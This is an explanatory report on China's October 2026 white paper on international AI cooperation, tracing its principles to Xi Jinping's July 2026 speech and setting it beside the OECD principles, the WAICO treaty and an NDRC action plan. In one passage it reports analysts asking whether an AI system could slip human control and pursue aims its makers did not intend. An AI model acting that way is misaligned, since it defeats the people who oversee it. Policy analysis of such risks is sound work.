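# The October 2026 white paper on China's international cooperation in AI application and governance

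## What was published on 31 October 2026, and who stands behind it?

A group of Chinese institutions published the *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance* (《中国人工智能国际应用与治理合作白皮书》) in Beijing on 31 October 2026. It covers the help with artificial intelligence (AI) that China gives to other countries and China's part in making international rules for the technology. China's government had issued its own white paper in June that touched on the same subject. This report calls the two papers the October white paper and the June white paper.

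Much of the cooperation involves the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Chinese companies, universities and agencies have brought AI into farming, health care and weather forecasting there, and they train local people to use it. Chinese officials also argue that the United Nations should lead the governance of AI and that poorer countries should share in its benefits. The October white paper covers both this practical work and China's position on governance.

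A university school and a regional cooperation centre compiled the white paper with help from 24 other institutions, and it was released at an industry conference. These details come from the last paragraph of the fullest account, *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released*, which appeared on 2 November in the English edition of Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry. The article opens with what its two reporters call China's principle, that AI should put people first and serve "for the positive and good" (向上向善). A reader who saw only that opening would take the white paper for a government statement.

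### The launch

The conference was the 2026 AI+ Conference (GAI+C), which ran from 30 October to 1 November. The opening ceremony took place at the International Technology Trading Center in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, according to Jiang's (2026) China Youth Daily report, *2026“人工智能+”大会在北京开幕*.

According to Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *从创新链到应用链，2026人工智能+大会共探AI产业化路径*, a report for the Beijing News, five bodies hosted the event: the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Association, Zhongguancun Development Group, the Jiuyuan consortium (which works on common software for Chinese AI chips), a company that develops the Zhongguancun Science City, and a national centre that moves university AI research into industry. Three of the five are connected through Zhongguancun Development Group, a state-owned company under the Beijing city government. Its chair, Li Yan, told the conference that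 the group had led the founding of the AI association in March 2026, and that a body it set up with Haidian district and the Zhongguancun Academy runs the national centre.

Most of the main forum dealt with China's own computing industry. Zheng Weimin, the Tsinghua University professor who chairs the Jiuyuan consortium, gave the keynote on domestic computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Zheng argued that Chinese chips are becoming more numerous and performing better but still lack software, so buyers may spend what they save on chips on adapting programs to them. Zheng proposed a single layer of software that would let the same code run on any Chinese chip.

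The organisers made the international application and governance of AI one of the themes of the main forum, and the white paper came out of that theme. The same session also included the start of a scheme in which large state-owned companies offer their practical problems to AI developers, the release of a design for running large models on mixed Chinese chips, and a new test of how well robots learn from practice. Seven side forums and special events covered computing in space, traditional Chinese medicine and sport.

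The speakers also gave the occasion little diplomatic weight. China News Service's *2026 GAI+C大会在京举行 启动“央企人工智能场景共创伙伴计划”* (2026) quotes only one serving government official, Zhang Guangming, a deputy head of Haidian district, who spoke about turning research into local industry. Press reports of the launch mention no minister or diplomat.

### What the document contains

Zhang and Cheng describe a text in four parts: ideas, core capabilities, practical results and a vision for cooperation. The longer summary in Science and Technology Daily follows the same order. The compilers begin with four principles (openness, secure and controllable AI, inclusiveness and solidarity), then describe a shared technological foundation of models, computing power and training data. According to the compilers, China first exported single technologies and hardware, then complete systems for whole industries,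 and now shares open-source models, software tools, training and its experience of governance. The cases that follow include farm mechanisation in Brazil, eye screening for mothers in Africa, the MAZU weather-warning system, a course for African university teachers and an AI model for legal work. The compilers end by proposing further cooperation along four paths: sharing technology, projects that affect people's livelihoods, coordination on security, and capacity-building, which means helping a country gain the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI itself.

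None of the press reports links to the full text, and web searches turn up no public copy. Any account of the contents therefore relies on press reports, and nearly all the detail comes from one article of about 500 words. An article that short leaves out most of a white paper, so the paper may cover budgets, deadlines or methods for testing dangerous models even if the article doesn't mention them. The exact wording is also uncertain, because the English phrases in circulation may be the newspaper's own translation. Summaries tend to blur whether the compilers "propose", "support" or "will carry out" a form of cooperation, which makes it hard to tell how much they have promised.

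### The compilers

The first of the two lead compilers, the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, is part of Renmin University of China, a leading public university in Beijing. The school is named after Gaoling, the Chinese name of the investment firm Hillhouse, whose founder is a Renmin graduate and donor. The school is still a public body despite the private money, since Renmin is under the Ministry of Education and the Communist Party's central leadership appoints the university's heads. But Renmin's scholars publish a great deal that no ministry has adopted as policy, and a report from one of its schools carries only that school's authority.

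The second lead compiler, the China-SCO Countries AI Application Cooperation Center, is harder to identify. It is named after the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian intergovernmental group that includes China, Russia, India and Central Asian states. The center probably originated at a forum on AI cooperation that China held for SCO countries in Tianjin in 2025. China released a plan for an AI application centre at the forum and invited others to help build it, according to a People's Daily commentary from that June, *China-SCO AI forum charts path toward inclusive digital development* (He, 2025). The commentary does not specify which agency would run the centre or when it would start work. Because the name and purpose match, the planned centre is very likely the body that later worked on the white paper.

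Other centres of this kind exist. People's Daily Online's *智慧共享，合作共赢* (2026) mentions one for China and the countries of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. It also reports that President Xi Jinping pledged in July 2026 that China would build international AI application centres for ASEAN and other regional organisations. The China-SCO centre thus looks like part of a programme backed by China's top leadership, which places it closer to the government than a university school is. None of this shows that the SCO itself had a hand in the white paper. Its secretariat, its summits and its member states other than China are not credited in the reports of the launch.

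Science and Technology Daily names only one of the 24 co-compilers, the International Cooperation Center of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The NDRC is China's economic planning ministry and leads much of the country's AI cooperation abroad. The centre is classed in China as a public institution, which means that it belongs to the ministry and works for it, mainly on research and exchanges, but cannot make policy in its name. This is the closest known link between the October white paper and the central government. NDRC officials very probably knew of the text, and the centre is unlikely to have put its name to anything that contradicted the ministry. It is not known whether anyone in the ministry itself approved the text.

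The missing names also matter because the white paper is full of successful projects, and the compilers may have chosen some of their own. At least one project is a compiler's own work, since Renmin University built the legal AI model that appears in the part on security and governance. Some of the other 23 institutions may also be companies or agencies with projects in the document. The press reports do not settle this, but a full list of the co-compilers would.

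Zhang and Cheng report that the two lead bodies and others "jointly initiated" (联合发起) the white paper, whereas according to the English article they compiled it. The difference may only be a journalist's choice of words, but it leaves unclear how much of the drafting each institution did.

### What "white paper" means in China

In Britain or Canada, a white paper is normally a government's statement of what it intends to do. The Chinese term, *baipishu* (白皮书), can mean the same thing, but it also has a much looser meaning.

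In the strict sense, a Chinese white paper is a statement of official policy that the State Council Information Office publishes for the central government. Diplomats quote these papers, and foreign governments check them for changes in wording.

The October white paper is a white paper in the loose sense, meaning any substantial report on the state of a field. Universities, trade associations, companies and research institutes all publish them. One example is the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that is about as close to the government as the NDRC's centre is. The CAICT paper surveys technical progress, practical uses and efforts to make AI trustworthy, in China and elsewhere. Readers use it to learn how well-placed Chinese researchers see the industry, but it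 places no obligations on any ministry.

The June white paper, titled in English *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*, is an example of the first kind. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that the State Council Information Office presented it at a dedicated press conference at 10 a.m. on 17 June 2026. The speakers, who could each answer for a part of the government, included Wang Yi, the foreign minister and a member of the Party's Politburo; Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC; and, according to Zhou Yifei's *国家发展改革委：中国将探索开展人工智能监管合作* (2026), a deputy head of China's development-aid agency.

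The June white paper also covers climate, outer space and the reform of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, but its proposals on AI are fairly definite. The government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a global framework for governing AI under the UN, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*. It also called for preventing an arms race in AI and for keeping meaningful human control over weapons. At the press conference, Zhou Haibing added that China would explore cooperation with other countries on regulating AI and guarding against its risks. "Explore" is a cautious verb, but Zhou used it in public as an NDRC official, so other governments can hold the NDRC to it.

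Science and Technology Daily covered both documents. The headline of Liu (2026), *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理* ("Chinese government releases white paper, promoting global AI governance"), names the government as the issuer. The newspaper's English headline for the October document reports the release without naming an issuer.

When the NDRC wants to speak for itself, it publishes under its own name, as it did in July 2026, three months before the Beijing conference. That month it joined other ministries in publishing an action plan for AI cooperation with eight lines of work, as Wei and Yang (2026) report in *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》发布* for the state news agency Xinhua. On the same day it issued a casebook of ten stories about Chinese AI projects with other countries, the third in a yearly series. The October white paper's case studies resemble that casebook quite closely, but the white paper has a different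 name on its cover.

### How much attention it got, and how much weight it carries

The release probably drew little notice outside the conference. In China, Zhang and Cheng gave the white paper two sentences in a long article about chips, robots and state companies. Jiang gave it one sentence, and China News Service mentioned little beyond the title. Only Science and Technology Daily ran a story about it, in English for readers abroad. English-language news searches turn up no report by a foreign outlet, though newspapers in Brazil, Russia or the African partner countries may have covered it in other languages. The June white paper received more foreign coverage. Turkey's Anadolu Agency reported on it, and the broadcaster TRT World carried the story.

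"China released a white paper" is therefore only loosely accurate. The lead compilers and the one co-compiler named in the press all appear to be state institutions or to belong to one, the paper's reported principles follow official language, and a ministry's newspaper presented it to foreigners as China's view, so it should not be treated as independent scholarship. But no body with the power to commit the Chinese state is on record as having issued or adopted it, and a partner country could not hold Beijing to anything in it.

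The October white paper shows which projects well-connected institutions think are worth displaying and how they present them. A Renmin University school cannot set targets for the government, so readers looking for promises need the statements of people and ministries that can keep them. For example, People's Daily Online reports that Xi undertook in July to bring the MAZU weather system into use in 30 countries, which gave the government a target that outsiders can check.

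## Where do its principles come from, and what do they commit anyone to?

The principles at the front of the October white paper come from a speech Xi Jinping gave on 17 July 2026 at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai that has included talks on global governance since 2024. The white paper repeats Xi's guiding formula and his four main points in the same order. Xi presented the points as things all countries should do, but he attached no duty to them that another country could enforce.

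The table compares Science and Technology Daily's summary of the white paper with the official English text of Xi's speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), and with the Chinese original.

| October white paper, as reported | Xi's speech, official English | Xi's speech, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "people-centered approach", "for the positive and good" | "people-centered approach", "for the positive and for good" | 以人为本、向上向善 |
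| "openness and win-win" | "openness and win-win" | 开放共赢 |
| "secure and controllable" | "secure and controllable" | 安全可控 |
| "encouraging inclusiveness" | "encourage inclusiveness" | 鼓励包容并蓄 |
| "advocating solidarity" | "advocate solidarity" | 倡导和衷共济 |

Even allowing for the newspaper's translation, a match on the formula and all four headings is hard to put down to chance.

The compilers had good reason to follow Xi's July speech closely, because it gave Chinese institutions a full text to work from. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of outside specialists, that Xi rarely speaks about AI in public. He used to say most on the subject in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. This part of the white paper therefore restates Xi's position and reveals little about what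 the compilers think.

### The earlier versions

Most of the ideas are older than the speech. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) already called for a people-centered approach, AI "for good", open-source sharing, human control and more help for developing countries. It also covered matters that Xi left out in July 2026, including personal privacy and discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender.

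China's UN ambassador sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN did not adopt the Initiative, since any member state can request circulation and it involves no vote. The Initiative has remained a standard statement of China's position, and China (2025) submitted the same text again when it contributed to a UN panel on science and technology that November.

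The 2025 WAIC produced a longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). It has six principles: AI for good and in service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Thirteen points follow, on subjects from data to energy use. Although it is called an action plan, it mostly uses phrases like "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", and it gives no ministry or country a task with a deadline.

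Sovereignty no longer had its own heading in 2026, and Xi did not use the word in the speech. This was probably not a change of policy, because the chair's statement from the same conference lists respect for sovereignty as one of the basic principles of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

The slogan changed too. Until July 2026 officials paired "people-centered" with 智能向善, usually translated as "AI for good". Liu reported that Zhou Haibing of the NDRC used that version at the launch of the June white paper, and Xinhua quoted Zhou using it again just before the conference. In his speech, Xi then replaced the second half with 向上向善, but the chair's statement, released the same day, still had the old version. Reports of the October white paper use the newer phrase, which is further evidence that the paper draws on the speech.

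### What "for the positive and good" means

智能向善 literally means "intelligence toward good". It refers to the technology and fits with the UN's "AI for Good" programme. The newer phrase, 向上向善, means "upward and toward good". It does not mention AI, and "upward" suggests moral improvement. The official translation uses "positive", which English readers may take to mean simply "beneficial".

Chinese regulators had been using the phrase "upwards and in the direction of good" (向上向善) for years. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is a translation of binding rules for apps and websites that choose what users see. Under Article 6, companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and advance the use of algorithms "upwards and in the direction of good". A year later, rules on synthetic media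 such as deepfakes used the same phrase alongside a duty to keep to the correct political direction.

Under these rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides what is good and coordinates enforcement with the police and other agencies. In an earlier set of draft rules, the regulator wanted algorithms to steer users towards approved material on subjects like Xi Jinping Thought and away from celebrity gossip and extravagant lifestyles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*.

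Xi also uses this vocabulary near the end of the Chinese version of his speech, where he hopes that AI will become a strong 正能量, the same "positive energy" that Article 6 requires companies to spread. The official English version translates this as a "mighty force", which hides the connection.

The rules apply only in mainland China, and most of the speech is about prosperity, safety and access, so it should not be read as Xi asking other countries to adopt Chinese censorship. The 2023 Initiative instead calls on suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and obey those countries' laws. The Chinese version, unlike the English one, adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of those laws. On paper, then, each government decides what counts as good on its own territory.

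A conflict can arise when one product has to satisfy two governments. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, services for the public in China must uphold "socialist core values" and must not produce content that damages the country's image. A developer that trains one model for use in China and abroad may carry those limits into a country where the same content is legal. Neither the Initiative nor the speech contains a procedure for settling such a conflict.

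### What the four principles would rule out

**Openness and win-win.** Xi asked countries to encourage open source and sharing, and to spread AI through both old and new industries. Taken strictly, this principle would be grounds for criticizing any government that keeps technology from others, but its main target is probably the United States. In the 2023 Initiative, the ministry opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI. Chinese officials usually describe American controls on chip exports in these terms.

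It is less clear what the principle of openness commits China to. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, reports speculation that Chinese companies will soon stop giving their models away, because training is getting more expensive and strong open models are riskier to release. Schaefer thinks Xi signalled that China is not ready to give up open source. But if China did restrict it, officials could still claim to follow the principle, because Xi only asked countries to "encourage" openness, and the 2025 plan calls for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology without defining what is sensitive.

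**Secure and controllable AI.** Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always stay under human control. This last demand comes closest to a real prohibition, since it would rule out running a system people cannot control. But Xi gave no test for control and named no one to apply it. Arcesati points out that "controllable" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

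The speech went further than earlier ones. Xi separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, probably meaning flaws in the AI itself and harm from how people use it. He also spoke of preventing a loss of control, which Arcesati believes is his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and sees its prominence in July as a modest but real shift. Both analysts are cautious about what the shift will lead to. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry that an AI system could pursue aims its makers didn't intend.

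Xi also used this point to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. This again seems aimed at export controls. A government that restricts exports will say that the threat is real and its response proportionate, and no one can rule on that claim. China could defend its own restrictions in the same way.

**Inclusiveness.** Xi's heading for this principle in 2026 was 包容并蓄, which means making room for differences. He applied it to civilisations, arguing that AI should not wear away any country's culture and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. English readers will probably take the principle to mean that poor or marginalised people should have access to AI, but Chinese officials use a different word for that, 普惠, which translators also render as "inclusive". The 2025 plan uses 普惠 where the English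 version has "inclusiveness" in "fairness and inclusiveness".

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told the state broadcaster CCTV that developing countries worry that AI will represent some languages poorly. A model that works well only in a few major languages would go against the principle, but Xi set no measurable standard, such as a number of languages or a share of the training data. The common values are also imprecise. The 2023 Initiative lists them as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom, which governments with opposite ideas of democracy can all accept.

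Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, applies the principle to Taiwan, which is developing a language model from local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. That prediction concerns a very sensitive case, so it doesn't show how China would treat, say, a model in Swahili. But Xi spoke of the cultures of countries, so a minority within a country, or a place whose status China disputes, has no clear claim under the principle.

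Under **solidarity**, Xi called for an important role for the UN, closer alignment of national rules and technical standards, and help for the Global South so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice". The principle would count against a few rich countries writing the rules for everyone. Xi wanted a global framework "at an early date", the closest the four points come to a deadline. He also wanted it to rest on consensus, which would allow a few large states to delay it for years.

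The firm commitments in the speech come after the four points. Xi used "China will" for these pledges, which include the MAZU target and 5,000 training places for developing countries. He mostly used "we should" for the principles, and nobody could hold China to one such as "encourage inclusiveness" in the way they could to a pledge.

The principles may still have some force inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, describes officials' careful language there as guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers can publish. Partner countries would have no say in how Chinese regulators made these changes.

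### "People-centered" and "human-centred"

The phrase "people-centered" closely resembles "human-centred", which is common in Western AI policy, above all in the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD adopted its *AI principles* in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They overlap a good deal with the Chinese texts, especially the 2023 Initiative. Both call for human oversight, safe and traceable systems, privacy, non-discrimination and cooperation with developing countries.

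They differ mainly over whose rights come first. The OECD asks those who build and run AI to respect the freedom, dignity and autonomy of individuals, including freedom of expression, and to give anyone harmed by an AI decision enough information to challenge it. It made this emphasis clearer in 2024 by renaming its principle on "human centered values and fairness", which now begins with respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* records.

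In the 2023 Initiative, by contrast, the ministry refers to the rights and interests "of humanity" and gives countries "equal rights" to develop and use AI. It mentions the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups", but not freedom of expression or a right to challenge a decision. It also makes "social security" (社会安全, meaning the security of society rather than pensions and benefits) a condition of developing AI. The word "rights" does not occur in the speech of July 2026.

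Suppose a government uses AI to monitor its critics online. This is objectionable under the OECD principles even if the country's own law allows it, because it threatens privacy and free expression. The objection is much weaker under the Initiative. The ministry asks for privacy, but it specifically opposes the "illegal" collection of personal data, and the government doing the monitoring writes the law. The Initiative's respect for different social systems also gives outsiders little ground to complain.

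Chinese policy does give individuals some rights. The algorithm rules that Toner and colleagues translated let users in China switch off personalised recommendations, delete the labels a company has attached to them and demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. These rights are useful and more exact than anything in the OECD principles. But they protect people against companies, and the same rules require those companies to promote official values.

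The OECD principles share some of the Chinese principles' weaknesses. They contain no deadlines or penalties, and many of their duties apply only "as appropriate". The OECD reports that governments had listed over 1,000 AI policy initiatives by May 2023, but that does not show that anyone's rights are better protected. The OECD text is still more specific than the Chinese one, because it sets out what developers should disclose and to whom.

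### The case for broad principles

Vague wording lets states that disagree sign the same text. The Japan Times (2019) noted that China and Russia had not signed the OECD principles when ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, met that June. The ministers nonetheless committed themselves to a "human centered approach to AI", with non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's. China could therefore accept through the G20 much of what it had not signed at the OECD. A stricter text on free expression would probably have lost China's support.

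Countries can follow both sets of principles. Brazil, where the October white paper's farming project took place, had adhered to the OECD principles by December 2023, as had Argentina, Egypt and Peru, according to the OECD. These governments can accept Chinese technology offered in the name of solidarity and still apply the OECD's standards to it at home.

Principles without legal force can also become the basis for binding rules. Project DISCO, a technology-policy site, points out that many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia are based on the OECD's nonbinding 1980 privacy guidelines. For China's four principles to develop in the same way, legislators or standards bodies would have to define terms such as "controllable" and assign someone to check compliance. Chinese regulators have gone some way towards this at home with 向上向善 ("upward and toward good"), which companies in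 China already have to follow by law.

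## Which official Chinese policies does it build on?

The October white paper covers subjects on which the Chinese government had already issued documents with far more authority. The most binding is the treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will create legal duties for the countries that ratify it. A 2025 State Council policy and a July 2026 action plan from the NDRC and other departments direct Chinese officials, but foreign governments cannot enforce them. A Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, makes non-binding recommendations to all countries. Political statements such as the 2023 Initiative depend only on the leaders who made them keeping their promises.

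### WAICO's origins and members

According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for the organisation on 26 July 2025, at that year's WAIC, and mentioned Shanghai as a likely headquarters. Xi took up the proposal on 1 November at the APEC summit in South Korea and spoke of cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Governments had a text ready to sign less than a year after Li's speech. That is quick for a treaty, and the speed is easier to explain if it places few obligations on members.

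News reports link the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization to both 16 and 17 July 2026. Governments signed the agreement on the 16th, and Xi announced the new organisation when he opened the 2026 WAIC on the 17th, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's legislature and Russia's government both confirm the signing date in their later decisions to join. Stan (2026) also reported the signing on the 16th, in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* for The Next Web.

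Twenty-nine countries signed that day, all listed in Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement*. Eight more followed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
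| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 founding members, but by November China's foreign ministry was counting 38, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a Xinhua report. One more government had probably signed in the meantime.

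Lingua Sinica points out that no major Western economy joined WAICO. The United States, Britain, Japan and every member of the European Union are absent. This limits what WAICO could do about the most advanced AI, because any rules its members agreed on would not apply to American developers in the United States.

India's absence is more surprising. At the 2025 SCO summit in Tianjin, leaders including Prime Minister Narendra Modi adopted a joint statement on AI, in which they affirmed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use it. The other nine SCO members at the time have all signed the WAICO agreement. Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not in the table either, so WAICO covers only part of the Global South.

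Countries can join without giving up other partners. Brazil signed although it adheres to the OECD's principles, and Chinese officials told Xinhua that members remain free to work with anyone else.

### What the agreement provides

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement establishing it includes the "people-centered" principle, as does the October white paper.

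"Independent" means, among other things, that WAICO is not a UN agency. The UN did not create it and has no authority over it. However, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, a remark Chinese officials can use as an endorsement.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body of communications agencies in former Soviet states, lists more practical functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, helping different systems work together and supporting open-source development. Even voluntary standards can have commercial effects. If members adopt specifications that Chinese companies already follow, Chinese products will fit their systems with little extra work, while suppliers from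 elsewhere may have to adapt.

The agreement also has provisions on structure, decision-making and membership, according to Sun and Zhou's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), another Xinhua report. The official summaries leave open which organs WAICO will have, whether each member gets one vote and whether decisions need everyone's consent. Sun and Zhou do not list funding among the topics covered, although their list is not complete. Funding could matter as much as voting. If China pays most of the costs, a small member may have an equal vote but little say over which projects go ahead.

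WAICO will probably have little power over its members. Sun and Zhou describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will put no "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. Under Russian law, parliament must ratify a treaty that makes an international organisation's decisions binding on Russia. But Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin accepted the WAICO agreement by government decree, as Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, so the government's lawyers probably concluded that WAICO's decisions would not bind Russia. The agreement can still be a genuine treaty, with duties that concern running the organisation more than the conduct of AI developers.

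WAICO's first tasks also seem to have changed since the proposal. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later Sun and Zhou reported three lines of work:

- capacity-building, which they call the priority, through training, technical cooperation and joint research;
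- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, along with industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects;
- support for the UN's role in governance, including its Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

The policy talks that Sun and Zhou mention under the second point could still produce guidelines. But none of the three points deals specifically with safety, even though the agreement includes safety among WAICO's aims. A developing country that joins in the next few years can more reasonably expect courses and business contacts than help testing a dangerous model.

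### How far WAICO had got by December 2026

A government that signs a treaty approves its text and usually intends to join. In most cases, the treaty binds a country only after the country has ratified or accepted it and the treaty has entered into force. For example, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows a Brazilian minister, Esther Dweck, among the founding countries' representatives at the July ceremony, but Brazil's constitution also requires Congress to approve treaties.

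China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily reprinted from Xinhua. On 18 November, Russia's government published Mishustin's decree accepting the agreement, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

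The official accounts do not state how many ratifications the agreement needs before it enters into force. When foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed China's decision on 9 November, he still spoke of preparations to set WAICO up and promised to move it towards operation. WAICO was therefore probably still being set up at the start of December 2026, with 38 founding members and approval completed by at least two governments.

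The October white paper came out six days before China became the first country to ratify the agreement, so the agreement did not yet fully bind anyone. The policies already in force were those that the Chinese government had addressed to its own officials.

### The NDRC's action plan

The highest-ranking policy is the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council, China's cabinet, addressed it to every ministry and provincial government. It mostly concerns the use of AI inside China up to 2035, but in a section on global cooperation the State Council calls for helping countries of the Global South build AI capacity and for supporting the UN as the main channel of governance. Lower-level officials have to take account of such a document in their own plans, even where its wording is general.

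The NDRC and other departments gave more detail on cooperation abroad in the *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development*, published on 17 July 2026. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025, calls on all countries to act, while the 2026 plan comes from Chinese departments with staff and budgets.

Wei and Yang report that the NDRC presented the plan's eight actions as a response to UN appeals for cooperation on AI. The table below uses the English names from LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). It lists the most specific measure reported for each area, drawn from Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) and China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

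| Area | Action | Most specific measure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality data supply | Build and run trustworthy cross-border "data spaces" in selected sectors |
| Computing power | Inclusive access to AI computing power | Make computing services for AI more widely available |
| Ecosystems | Open-source ecosystem sharing | Build international open-source AI communities with other countries |
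| Industry | Deep AI enablement | Set up transnational platforms for industrial cooperation |
| Talent | Joint cultivation of digital and intelligent talent | Support digital and AI capacity-building in developing countries |
| Rules and standards | Joint development of rules and standards | Coordinate how countries develop them |
| Governance | Collaboration on AI safety governance | Strengthen cooperation on AI security and governance |
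| Ethics | AI for Good | Develop and use AI for the benefit of humanity |

The reported measures on data, open source and industry describe things that someone could build. Those on computing power, rules, governance and ethics add little to the titles of their actions. The plan itself may be more precise, but neither newspaper mentions a budget, a deadline or a target number of countries.

The data measure may depend more directly on the Chinese government than the others do. A data space lets organisations share data under agreed technical and legal rules. Chinese law restricts the export of personal data and of data that the authorities consider important, so a Chinese organisation cannot freely share its records with a foreign hospital or factory. Chinese regulators can relax or simplify these export rules themselves, but they cannot create an international open-source community by decree,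 because it needs willing programmers in several countries.

It is also unclear who will carry out the plan. The English and Chinese summaries name the NDRC and mention unnamed "other" departments, but assign none of the eight actions to a particular body. Companies, which develop most of China's leading AI models, would do much of the work. Yan Yijun, a vice president of the Shanghai developer MiniMax, told Global Times that the company would keep working with partners "in an open spirit", which does not commit it to a specific project.

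Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told the same newspaper that the plan was the "substantive implementation" of the four-point proposal that China made at the 2026 WAIC. That seems too strong, because the NDRC released the plan on the day of Xi's speech and the reported measures mostly encourage, promote or support activities. The plan is better understood as giving officials permission and direction. For example, an NDRC department that wants money for a training course in Laos can now cite the plan, but the government of Laos cannot use it to demand the course.

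Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, expects computing services for developing countries to be a key focus. "Computing services" could mean anything from free computing time for a university to ordinary cloud services sold by a Chinese company. Without a price or a quantity, a partner country cannot tell which of these the plan offers.

### The UN resolution of 2024

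China also drafted UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, whose own resolution on safe and trustworthy AI China had supported a few months earlier.

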